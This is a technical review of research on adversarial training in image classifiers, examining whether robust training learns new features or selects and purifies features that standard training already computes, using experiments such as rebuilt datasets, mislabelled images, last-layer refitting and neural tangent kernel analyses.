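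To study one layer of the ResNet-34, they first trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then froze all the layers below the chosen one and reset the rest to random weights. They gave these upper layers 50 epochs of standard training, then continued with adversarial training until the network's accuracy matched that of the first adversarial run.

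Starting from the standard weights favours a high θ, and stopping early gives the weights little time to change. The "standard" layer also gets its input from frozen robust layers, so it isn't part of a standard network. If those lower layers contain features that standard training would never find, this comparison includes them from the start and doesn't test whether standard training would learn them.

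Allen-Zhu and Li had good reasons for these choices. Two neurons can swap places without changing what the network computes, and θ would then compare the wrong pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped training early partly to avoid this. Separately trained networks are even harder to compare, since nobody knows all the ways different weights can implement the same function. Even two runs that begin with the same random weights can reach different weights because they process the data in a different order.

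Allen-Zhu and Li ran adversarial training from a random start, but compared only its accuracy with that of runs that started from standard weights. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 45.7% robust accuracy and 71.6% clean accuracy from a random start, and 46.0% and 73.7% from standard weights. Across four attack settings, the two robust accuracies never differed by more than half a point. The starting point thus makes little difference to how robust the network becomes, but two equally robust networks may still have different features. They expect adversarial training from a random start to avoid the dense mixtures altogether, instead of learning and then removing them. Testing this with θ would require a way to match neurons across separately trained networks, and a second standard network as a control.

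Other experiments in the paper support the dense mixtures more directly than θ does. Allen-Zhu and Li reconstructed adversarial perturbations as combinations of a robust network's features. Perturbations that fooled the standard network required many more features than those that fooled the robust network, as one would expect if dense mixtures make the standard network vulnerable. They also found that standard training left the network with 0% robust accuracy even when it trained only the upper layers on top of frozen robust ones, so it can produce a fragile classifier even from robust features. These results make it plausible that purification is part of the explanation, but they do not show that adversarial training adds nothing.

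### A robust feature that standard training neglects

Li and Li plant two features for each class, a robust one, u, and a non-robust one, v. Each input consists of patches, and each patch contains one of the two features for the correct class y, plus noise:

$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad \text{or} \quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p$$

Robust patches have strength α, which is well above the perturbation limit, and non-robust patches have strength β, which is at or below it. As in the earlier simulation, there are enough non-robust patches that their feature grows faster at the start of training.

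In Li and Li's data, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's, a network can classify ordinary inputs without any robust features. They prove that a network using only u and a network using only v can both fit the training data almost perfectly. Their two main theorems show that standard training leads to a network that recognises the non-robust features and fails on nearly all attacked inputs, while adversarial training leads to one that recognises the robust features and withstands nearly all attacks. Both theorems assume random starting weights, so the adversarial result cannot be a side effect of starting from a standard network.

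In the simulation, the attack can cancel a non-robust patch completely but at most 60% of a robust one. A feature's growth rate scales with the cube of the fraction left after the attack, so the robust feature keeps at least 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its original rate. It may grow slowly, but it keeps growing after the non-robust one has stalled.

This result shows that adversarial training can learn a robust feature that standard training does not, at least for this data. The feature may not be entirely new, though, since standard training gives it a tiny weight.

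### Measuring robust features on real images

Li and Li propose feature learning accuracy, a measure meant for both real images and planted features. It is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly when only one kind of feature is present. On synthetic data, they test the robust features by replacing every non-robust feature with zeros, and they test the non-robust features by zeroing the robust ones.

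Real images have no planted features to delete, so Li and Li generated substitutes whose representations in a reference network match those of the originals. They used a robust reference network to make the robust set and a standard one to make the non-robust set. They then tested standard and adversarially trained networks on both sets for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

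| Dataset | Training | Robust set | Non-robust set | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 44.61% | 88.11% | 99.56% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 69.19% | 39.49% | 99.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 61.26% | 91.79% | 95.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 67.88% | 10.88% | 86.28% |
| SVHN | Standard | 65.38% | 73.91% | 96.84% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 77.04% | 35.50% | 91.99% |

Li and Li read these results as confirming their theory, since adversarial training raises the robust score and lowers the non-robust score on every dataset. But the standard network's robust scores are surprisingly high. It scores 44.61% on MNIST, where guessing among ten classes would give about 10%, so it already responds to much of what a robust network represents. The adversarially trained network scores only 69.19% on the same images, so the realistic maximum is far below 100%. After subtracting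 10 percentage points from both networks' scores to account for guessing, the standard network's score is 58% of the adversarially trained network's on MNIST, 83% on SVHN and 89% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that adversarial training selects among features that standard training also learns, more than it adds new ones. It raises the robust score by less than 7 points but lowers the non-robust score by about 81 points, almost to chance. On MNIST, the robust score rises by nearly 25 points. This increase could more plausibly come from new features, but it could also come from features that the standard network had already learned but used too little to affect its answer.

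The score cannot distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on which class gets the highest output. Suppose a network gives the correct class's robust feature a weight of 0.05 and the wrong class's a weight of 0.01. It will classify inputs containing only robust features perfectly, but on ordinary inputs the non-robust features may outweigh the robust ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network relies on robust features when it classifies ordinary inputs. A score like 44.61% is also ambiguous. The network may have learned some robust features well and missed others, learned all of them poorly, or made errors because of artefacts in the generated images.

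The names of the two sets are also approximate. A standard network's representation may contain robust features as well as fragile ones, so images that preserve it may contain both. This may be why the adversarially trained networks still score well above 10% on the non-robust sets for MNIST and SVHN.

Li and Li also used the reference networks to attack separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They changed each image by at most 8/255 to move its representation in a reference network towards that of an image from another class. Attacks through a standard reference network made a standard classifier mistake cats for dogs 71.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for attacks through a robust reference network. For an adversarially trained classifier, the rates were 9.6% through the standard network and 19.4% through the robust one. This is good evidence that non-robust features cause most adversarial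 examples in standard networks. But the 11.3% rate does not show that standard networks lack robust features, since an attack within the 8/255 limit can hardly move a robust feature.

### A complex feature that neither kind of training uses

In Li and Li's data, the robust feature is no harder to learn than the non-robust one. Shah and colleagues planted features that differ in complexity, which they define as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. The simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needs one piece. The values of a 5-slab feature fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so the boundary needs four pieces, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

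To find out which features a trained network relies on, researchers shuffle a feature's values across examples so that it no longer carries any information about the label. If performance falls to chance, the network relied on that feature, whereas unchanged performance means the network did not use it.

In one dataset, a single simple feature and 49 different 5-slab features each predict the label perfectly. Standard networks of several architectures used only the simple feature. Shuffling it reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, but small fully connected networks still did not use the complex ones and reached only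 about 95%.

Shah and colleagues found the same preference in more realistic images, made by placing a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Four modern image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined this preference and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

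To test whether adversarial training overcomes the preference for simple features, Shah and colleagues made the complex features more robust than the simple ones. Each input had ten simple 5-slab features, with a narrow gap between the bands, and ten complex 7-slab features, with a gap three times as wide. A classifier that used only the 5-slab features could withstand ℓ2 attacks of size up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty features could withstand attacks up to about 0.62. The networks were large enough to represent the more robust classifier, and the wider ones could learn the 7-slab features from the 6,000 training examples through standard training.

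Adversarially trained networks became somewhat more robust by combining several of the 5-slab features, but they ignored all the more complex 7-slab features and fell short of the robustness they could have reached. This is evidence against the assumption that adversarial training forces a network to learn whatever robust features the data contain. The result comes from small fully connected networks trained on artificial data, so it may not apply to large image classifiers.

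When all the features were equally simple, standard networks with different random starting weights came to rely on different ones. Some of the 5-slab features in an adversarially trained network may therefore be missing from one standard network but present in another. Comparing the adversarially trained network with only the first standard network would wrongly suggest that adversarial training had added those features.

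The shuffling test measures only which features a network relies on. In a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues prove that standard training hardly changes the network's random initial weights on the complex feature. Those weights still pass on some information about the feature, so a readout from many neurons might recover it even if the network never uses it.

Shah and colleagues also found that a network's starting weights can affect which features it ends up with, and this is a reason to worry about Allen-Zhu and Li's starting weights. They took a network that already relied on complex 7-slab features and continued standard training on data that included a simple feature. The network began to use the simple feature but still relied partly on the 7-slab features, which networks with random starting weights ignored.

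### How the planted features decide the answer

These experiments differ in whether the robust feature is easy to learn and whether a network needs it to classify ordinary inputs.

| | Ordinary inputs require the robust feature | Another feature is enough for ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to learn** | Standard training learns it and adversarial training purifies it (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Standard training neglects it and adversarial training learns it (Li and Li) |
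| **Hard to learn** | Standard training learns it when simpler features are absent (Shah and colleagues) | Both kinds of training ignore it (Shah and colleagues) |

In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, all the predictive features are robust, equally easy to learn, and similarly important to the label. Standard training therefore learns all of them, leaving none for adversarial training to add. Their theorem explains how such features become fragile, but it cannot rule out that real images contain robust features that standard training does not learn.

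Li and Li's result depends on the non-robust feature being more common. In their simulation, the sum of a feature's cubed strengths sets its early growth rate, and this sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. If one of the fifteen non-robust patches became robust, the sums would be 16 and 14. Standard training might well learn the robust feature then, because it would have a slight advantage from the start.

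Shah and colleagues argue that whether a network uses a feature depends on how much more complex it is than the other available features. Their standard networks readily used 5-slab features when no simpler feature was available, and adversarial training got networks to combine several of them. Adversarial training failed only with the 7-slab features, which appeared alongside simpler ones.

Photographs probably contain features of all these kinds, so adversarial training could purify some, add others and miss the rest. Researchers can test a measure on all three synthetic datasets before applying it to photographs. A measure of which features a network uses should detect a new robust feature only in Li and Li's data. A readout may detect nothing new even there, because the standard network still encodes the feature weakly.

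## Testing with images that keep only one network's features

Li and Li made their robust image sets with a procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. The procedure uses a trained robust network to rebuild each photograph, keeping what that network responds to and, as far as possible, nothing else that indicates the class.

Researchers use rebuilt images in two tests. In the first, they train a new network on the images to see what standard training learns when robust features are the only useful ones. In the second, they show the images to a network that has already had standard training, to see whether it responds to those features. Only the second directly tests whether adversarial training learns features that standard training does not.

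### Rebuilding a training set

Ilyas and colleagues began with a ResNet-50 that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. For each training photograph x with label y, they then did the following:

1. They recorded g(x), the robust network's activations in the last layer before the output.
2. They picked another training photograph, x₀, at random and without regard to the label of x.
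3. They changed the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent so that its activations approached g(x), taking 1,000 steps of length 0.1 and keeping every pixel value in the valid range.
4. They added the result, x_r, to a new training set with the label y.

The third step searches for

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Suppose x shows a frog and x₀ shows a truck. The finished image produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as the frog image did. Any feature that the robust network does not use should still have the value it had in the truck image. Since x₀ is chosen at random, that value is unrelated to the label "frog" across the set, so a new network cannot learn the class from it. This reasoning assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that optimising the image to match the robust network's features leaves all other features unchanged.

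The result is usually called the robustified dataset. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network instead of the robust one to make a non-robust dataset, whose images tend to look like x₀ rather than x. The researchers then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Attacked, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
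|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself make a network robust. The images also do not simply encode the weights of the robust ResNet-50, since Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained other architectures on these images.

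Standard training can therefore learn at least partly robust features once competing features are removed. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) treat the robustified dataset as a counterexample to the idea that some ingredient of standard training, such as stochastic gradient descent, makes networks fragile on every dataset. They also say that they never meant to blame adversarial examples on the data alone.

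The table does not show whether standard training learns the same features from ordinary photographs. The results would look the same whether a standard network never learned them or learned them but relied more on fragile features. Removing features can mislead because it can change what a network learns. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, learned complex features only when a simpler one was absent. The robustified dataset was also built from features that a robust network had already learned, so a new network may learn features from these images that it would never have learned from photographs.

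### Mislabelled images and robust feature leakage

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, which gave the evidence against containment, used two training sets. They altered each photograph with an attack limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and labelled it with the attack's target class. In one set, they chose that class at random. In the other, they used the class listed after the true one, so every picture of a frog was labelled "horse". Standard training on the random-label set gave 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the shifted-label set gave 43.7%.

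In the shifted-label set, robust and fragile features both predict the training labels, so a network can learn from either. A network that relied on fragile features would classify an ordinary frog as a frog, while one that relied on robust features would call it a horse. Ilyas and colleagues' network gave the correct class for 43.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. If its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the shifted class would have received about 6.3%. So standard training led the network to rely more on fragile features, but it probably learned some robust ones as well. The training set also favored fragile features more than ordinary photographs do, because the attack had added strong fragile evidence for the label to every image.

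The random-label set is harder to interpret because robust features can leak into it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by 0.1. The random labels are at first uncorrelated with this feature. The attack then moves the feature towards the new label, so a cat labelled "cat" has the value 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" has 0.9. Averaged over both animals and both labels, the product of feature and label rises from 0 to 0.1. A network can learn the robust feature from this weak correlation.

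Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier can learn from robust features in the mislabelled images. He took ten features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier, choosing features whose robustness he could verify by calculation. He trained a linear classifier on only these features of the mislabelled images and tested it on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set, compared with 10% for guessing.

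Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for a subset of ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so the leaked features account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, since a deep robust network might extract more.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the concern was valid and was one of their reasons for building the shifted-label set. In that set, robust features point to the wrong class, so leakage can only lower test accuracy. Goh agrees that the result for that set is valid.

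Neither mislabelled set shows that every adversarial example uses fragile but informative features. Preetum Nakkiran, another critic, deliberately constructed attacks that did not transfer to other networks, and training on the resulting images did not produce a useful classifier. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this. They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, after which 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false class, while 85.7% of the non-transferable ones went back to the true class. Non-transferable attacks seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

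### Showing rebuilt images to an ordinary standard network

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon applied the rebuilding procedure to the test set instead of the training set. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ2 limits from 0 to 1 and rebuilt the whole test set from each network's features. They then showed the rebuilt images to a separate standard network trained only on ordinary photographs. If the standard network classifies these images well, it already responds to something that the robust network uses.

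The table gives most of their results, along with those of a robust network trained at a limit of 1/2.

| Training limit of the network used for rebuilding | Accuracy of standard network | Accuracy of robust network (limit 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| 1/256 | 77.3% | 10.0% |
| 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| 1/8 | 79.0% | 44.5% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% |
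| 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |
| Original photographs | 94.1% | 86.5% |

At a limit of 1/2, the standard network classifies 69.2% of the images correctly. The robust network scores 86.5%, the same as on the original photographs, presumably because Springer and colleagues used it to rebuild these images. After subtracting 10 points from each score for guessing, the standard network reaches 77% of the robust network's score, which is the realistic maximum. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training replaces most of a network's features with new ones.

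The standard network's accuracy peaks at a limit of 1/32 and then declines. Springer and colleagues suggest that as the limit grows, networks ignore more useful features, so the rebuilt images contain less for any classifier to use. One would also expect a decline if more robust networks had more features that the standard network lacks. In the row for a limit of 1, which partly tests Springer and colleagues' explanation, the robust network trained at 1/2 also does worse on the rebuilt images than on photographs, scoring 70.0%. At most, the remaining gap of about 14 points between it and the standard network could come from something that robust networks share and standard ones lack. At a limit of 1/4, the standard network beats the robust one, as one would expect if it still has features that stronger adversarial training discards.

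Springer and colleagues use the first row to argue for a bolder conclusion, that robust features are more universal, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to share them. Their standard network did worse on images rebuilt from another standard network than on those rebuilt from most of the robust ones. As further evidence, they created adversarial examples for one network and tried them on six other standard architectures. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class rarely transferred from a standard network but transferred far better from a slightly robust one, with the best results at a limit of about 1/16.

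Research on model metamers, which are images optimised to match a network's activations at some layer, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) measures how often other networks assign a metamer to the same class as the original network. For metamers from late layers, this share was usually below 0.2 in earlier experiments, but it averaged 0.42 when the metamers matched the activations of several networks at once, which favours features that the networks share. People also have trouble recognising late-layer metamers. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues compared several ways to make metamers more recognisable to people. Adversarial training helped most, but it did not make them fully recognisable.

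Like Li and Li's score, this test measures only whether the predicted class is right, and a few shared features may be enough for that. The standard network might recognise a frog while missing most of what the robust network represents about it.

Springer and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-9, a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the standard network scored 76.7% at a limit of 1/32 and 54.6% at 1/2. These figures deserve little weight because the "dog" class combines 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used, and the researchers do not mention balancing the data. Without balancing, a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. They give chance accuracy as 11.1%, which is correct only if the classes are equally large.

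### Patterns that only the standard network uses

The rebuilt images may also contain patterns that the standard network uses but the robust network does not. If so, the standard network might recognise the frog without having any of the robust network's features.

A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the robust network has one feature, r(x) = a·x, and the standard network has a fragile feature, t(x) = b·x. Both have variance one, and they are uncorrelated on photographs. Gradient descent on r moves the starting image x₀ in the direction of a until r has the desired value:

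$$x_r = x_0 + \frac{r(x) - r(x_0)}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

The fragile feature then takes the value

$$t(x_r) = t(x_0) + \frac{\|b\|}{\|a\|}\cos\theta\,\bigl(r(x) - r(x_0)\bigr)$$

where θ is the angle between a and b. If the two vectors are at right angles, t keeps its old value, as the procedure assumes. But a fragile feature has a long weight vector. Suppose that b is 14 times as long as a and that cos θ is only 0.05. The multiplier is then 0.7, and t has a correlation of about 0.5 with r on the rebuilt images, despite having none on photographs. So the fragile features that the procedure is supposed to remove are the ones most likely to leak through.

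In this example, the leak arises by chance from the geometry, and it could just as easily mislead the standard network as help it. Springer and colleagues propose a more systematic link, which they call entanglement. A fragile feature might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, which is a small part of a larger robust pattern. An image rebuilt to look like a dog to the robust network will probably include the nose.

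They tested for entanglement with two classifiers trained to use fragile features, one on random-label images and one on shifted-label images. If the rebuilt images contained no useful fragile patterns, the first should score about 10% on them and the second should score lower. On images rebuilt at a limit of 1/2, the first scored 23.4% and the second 14.3%, so rebuilt images do contain useful fragile patterns. On ordinary photographs, the two classifiers scored 46.8% and 21.9%.

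These scores also give a rough idea of how much the patterns help the standard network. When Springer and colleagues replaced the photographs with rebuilt images, the two classifiers each kept about 36% of their above-chance accuracy, while the standard network kept about 70%. If the standard network had relied on fragile patterns alone, it would probably have lost about as much as the classifiers did. It probably responds to some of the robust features too, though two weak classifiers trained on attacked images are an imperfect guide to what a standard network's fragile features can do.

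The same leakage affects training on the robustified dataset. Crawford and colleagues found that such datasets still contain non-robust features, and they believe this is why networks trained on them are much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with frozen robust layers suggests another, compatible explanation, which is that standard training might produce a fragile classifier even from images without non-robust features.

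### Other training methods and stronger attacks

Networks trained on the robustified dataset seem less robust under stronger attacks. Ilyas and colleagues tested them carefully by the standards of 2019. At a limit of 0.25, they tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second loss function, and robust accuracy levelled off at about 48%. But both attacks follow the network's gradient, which can be misleading, and AutoAttack appeared only a year later. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe then reported in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) that networks trained on the robustified dataset were not truly robust.

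Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of two robust networks, used standard training on the resulting datasets, and compared the trained networks' accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack.

| Robust network used for rebuilding | Attack limit | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
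|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 15.71% | 3.65% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 6.36% | 0.54% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.5 (ℓ2) | 13.96% | 5.03% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 4/255 (ℓ∞) | 17.63% | 3.52% |

Li and colleagues suspect that a network trained on the rebuilt images, which come from a PGD-like search, learns to mask its gradients from PGD. In the conference version of their paper, they conclude that the extracted robust features are not robust even under ordinary supervised training. In a revised version, they limit this conclusion to comparisons across training methods and say only that the supervised classifier shows limited robustness. The revision seems fair, because they did not test the smaller ℓ2 limit of 0.25, where Ilyas and colleagues found most of the robustness.

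Their main experiment tests whether the extracted features remain useful under supervised training and three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear readout to predict the class and tested it on ordinary photographs. They report its accuracy as a share of the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original photographs.

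| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Robustified dataset | Non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 |

The robustified dataset works well with every training method, but the non-robust dataset works well only with supervised training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and are not truly useful.

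A simpler explanation is that the low scores may reflect how faint the patterns in the non-robust images are, more than whether those patterns carry information. Each image was kept within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of its starting photograph, so it looks like an unrelated picture with a faint pattern on top. Supervised training strongly favors learning the pattern because nothing else predicts the label, while a method that never uses the labels does little to favor it.

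Other training methods have non-robust features of their own. Li and colleagues built images from noise to carry a contrastive network's non-robust features. New contrastive networks reached 60.0% accuracy on these images, and supervised networks only 18.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures and poorly between training methods. But the methods' features are not sharply separated. Attacks based on the full contrastive loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simplified attack that just pushed the representation away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%.

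These experiments show that "a standard network" is too vague a baseline for testing whether adversarial training learns features that standard training does not. Two networks trained on unmodified photographs may have quite different fragile features if only one of them used labels. The features of robust networks seem easier to learn whatever the training method, at least once someone has isolated them.

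### Checking a test with rebuilt images

Results can depend heavily on the starting image. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their procedure from random noise, using 10,000 steps. Clean accuracy after training on the robustified dataset hardly changed, going from 85.40% to 84.10%. For the non-robust dataset, it fell from 87.68% to 45.60%, perhaps because the images no longer resembled photographs. The two datasets therefore look about equally useful with the original starting images but very different with noise.

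Traces of the starting image can also hide features that a network has. In Springer and colleagues' table, the robust network scores 9.9% on images rebuilt from a standard network. This is about what it would score by classifying the starting image, which has the right class one time in ten. Images rebuilt from standard or slightly robust networks still look much like their starting images, so the original content may sometimes outweigh the rebuilt features. The standard network's 58.3% on images from another standard network may be too low for this reason, which weakens the comparison behind the claim that robust features are more universal. Researchers could check by counting how often a network answers with the class of the starting image.

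The optimisation may also stop too early. On CIFAR-10, the robust network classified images rebuilt at the limit it was trained at as well as it classified photographs, so the search probably succeeded. On ImageNet-9, a robust network trained at a limit of 1 scored 82.9% on photographs but only 56.0% on images rebuilt at that limit. The search may not have been able to change these images enough. If the step sizes are distances, as in Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, Springer and colleagues' search could move an image by at most 20 on either dataset, although the ImageNet-9 images have four times as many pixels. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to 100 on CIFAR-10.

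The robust network also needs testing for robustness. Springer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with steps of length 0.5. That is at least as large as the whole perturbation limit for every network except the one with a limit of 1. Training against such a coarse attack may leave a network less robust than its limit suggests, and images rebuilt from that network would then keep fragile features.

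| Problem | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns change along with robust ones | The standard network seems to have robust features that it lacks | Show the images to a classifier trained only on fragile features |
| Robust features leak into mislabelled images | Fragile features seem more useful than they are | Use shifted labels instead of random ones |
| The starting image remains visible | The standard network seems to lack features that it has | Count answers that match the starting image, and vary the start |
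| The optimisation stops too early | The standard network seems to lack features that it has | Report how well the source network classifies its own rebuilt images |
| The attack used for evaluation is weak | Networks trained on rebuilt images seem too robust | Use AutoAttack at several limits |
| The attack used to train the source network is weak | The "robust" images keep fragile features | Measure the source network's own robust accuracy |

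## Testing whether a standard network's features are enough for robustness

A more direct test tries to make a standard network robust without letting it learn new features. If deleting or reweighting its existing features makes it as robust as adversarial training does, then robustness does not require additional features.

Success in such a test shows that the standard network's features are sufficient for robustness, but adversarial training might still learn new ones. If the test fails, the robust features may be missing, they may be mixed with fragile parts that the permitted changes cannot remove, or the search may have been too weak. Most results fall between success and failure, so researchers need to compare them with those of an adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

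The available tests differ in how much the researcher may change.

| What the researcher may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| The weights of the last layer | All the activations below it |
| The weights on a much larger set of features | The features, which depend on the architecture and the starting weights |
| Which weights to delete | The values of the weights that remain |
| All the weights | The network's output on clean images, approximately |

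If a researcher can make a standard network robust by changing very little of it, that is good evidence that the network already had the features it needed. The evidence is much weaker if the method allows large changes, because those changes may have created the features.

### Refitting only the last layer

In the strictest test, the researcher freezes every layer of a standard network except the last and fits a new last layer adversarially. If φ(x) is the vector of frozen activations and W the new weights, the fit solves

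$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\bigl(W\varphi(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\right]$$

This is ordinary adversarial training except that only W changes. The attack still alters pixels, and its gradients pass through the frozen layers. In a typical CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, an older image classifier, W has 2,560 of about 15.3 million weights, so training has very little room to build new features.

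The fit succeeds if some weighted sum of the activations separates the classes by more than an attacker can shift it. This can happen even if every neuron is fragile, as long as the fragile parts cancel in the sum. If the fit fails at the last layer, it is worth repeating at earlier layers, because the network may compute a robust feature and then discard it. The same fit on an untrained network gives a baseline, and on a robust network it gives a realistic maximum.

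Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, ran the converse experiment. They froze all but the last layer of adversarially trained networks and trained a new last layer on clean images for 15 epochs. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each network attacked at the ℓ2 limit used in its training.

| Limit (ℓ2) | Clean, original | Clean, refitted | Attacked, original | Attacked, refitted |
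|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

Refitting raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, and both effects were generally larger for networks trained at larger limits. Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were similar, with a few small exceptions at limits of 0.5 and 1. The activations of a robust network therefore still contain fragile information about the class, which its original last layer mostly does not use. Carletti and colleagues suggest that this information may be left over from early in training, when the attacks were too weak to discourage it.

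The table is also evidence against the simplest version of selection, in which adversarial training changes only the weights in the last layer. If that were true, refitting the last layer on clean images would undo the effect, and robust accuracy would fall to nearly zero. Instead, the refitted network kept 98% of its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5, 61% at a limit of 2 and 30% at a limit of 4. (The first figure may be too high, since the attack took steps of length 1, twice the limit.) So a good part of the robustness comes from the features. Adversarial training could still have selected those features in earlier layers, from among the ones that a standard network computes.

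Retraining more layers does more damage, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with frozen robust lower layers.

### Reweighting the features of a kernel

The last layer's activations are a small set of features. A much larger set comes from asking how the network's output would respond to a small change in each of its weights. Near its starting weights w₀, a network with p weights is approximately linear in them:

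$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{p} (w_i - w_{0,i})\,\frac{\partial f(x; w_0)}{\partial w_i}$$

Each derivative is a fixed function of the image, so it is a feature, and the changes in the weights act as a linear readout of these features. For a weight in the last layer, the derivative is the activation that the weight multiplies. Refitting the last layer is therefore a special case of this readout.

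The neural tangent kernel, written Θ(x, x′), measures how similar two images are by multiplying the derivatives for the two images and adding up the products. For extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small training steps, the approximation becomes exact. Training can then only select among features that the architecture and starting weights have already determined, by reweighting them.

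Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this setting to examine robust and non-robust features one at a time. They computed the similarity between every pair of training images and split the resulting matrix into its eigenvectors vᵢ, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvector gives one feature:

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\, \Theta(x, X)^\top v_i v_i^\top Y$$

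Here X is the set of training images and Y their labels. The sum of all the features is the fully trained model's prediction. Training fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first.

Tsilivis and Kempe measured each feature's usefulness by classifying held-out images with that feature alone, and its robustness by attacking it with the fast gradient sign method. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and easy to interpret. One seemed to represent the image's dominant colour, and another horizontal edges. Many of the other features were useful but fragile and looked like noise. Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero, even if guessing would do better, which is a lower standard than that of Ilyas and colleagues.

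They then tested selection directly by ranking the features by robustness and keeping only the top few. This gave some robustness when telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, and an intermediate number of features worked best. On all ten digits of MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, no number of features gave reasonable accuracy without sacrificing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to be enough on their own, at least for the models they studied.

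Their procedure may have missed a robust combination of features, though. They ranked features individually, so they would have thrown out two fragile features even if the fragile parts cancel when combined. They also did not refit the weights on the remaining features to resist an attack.

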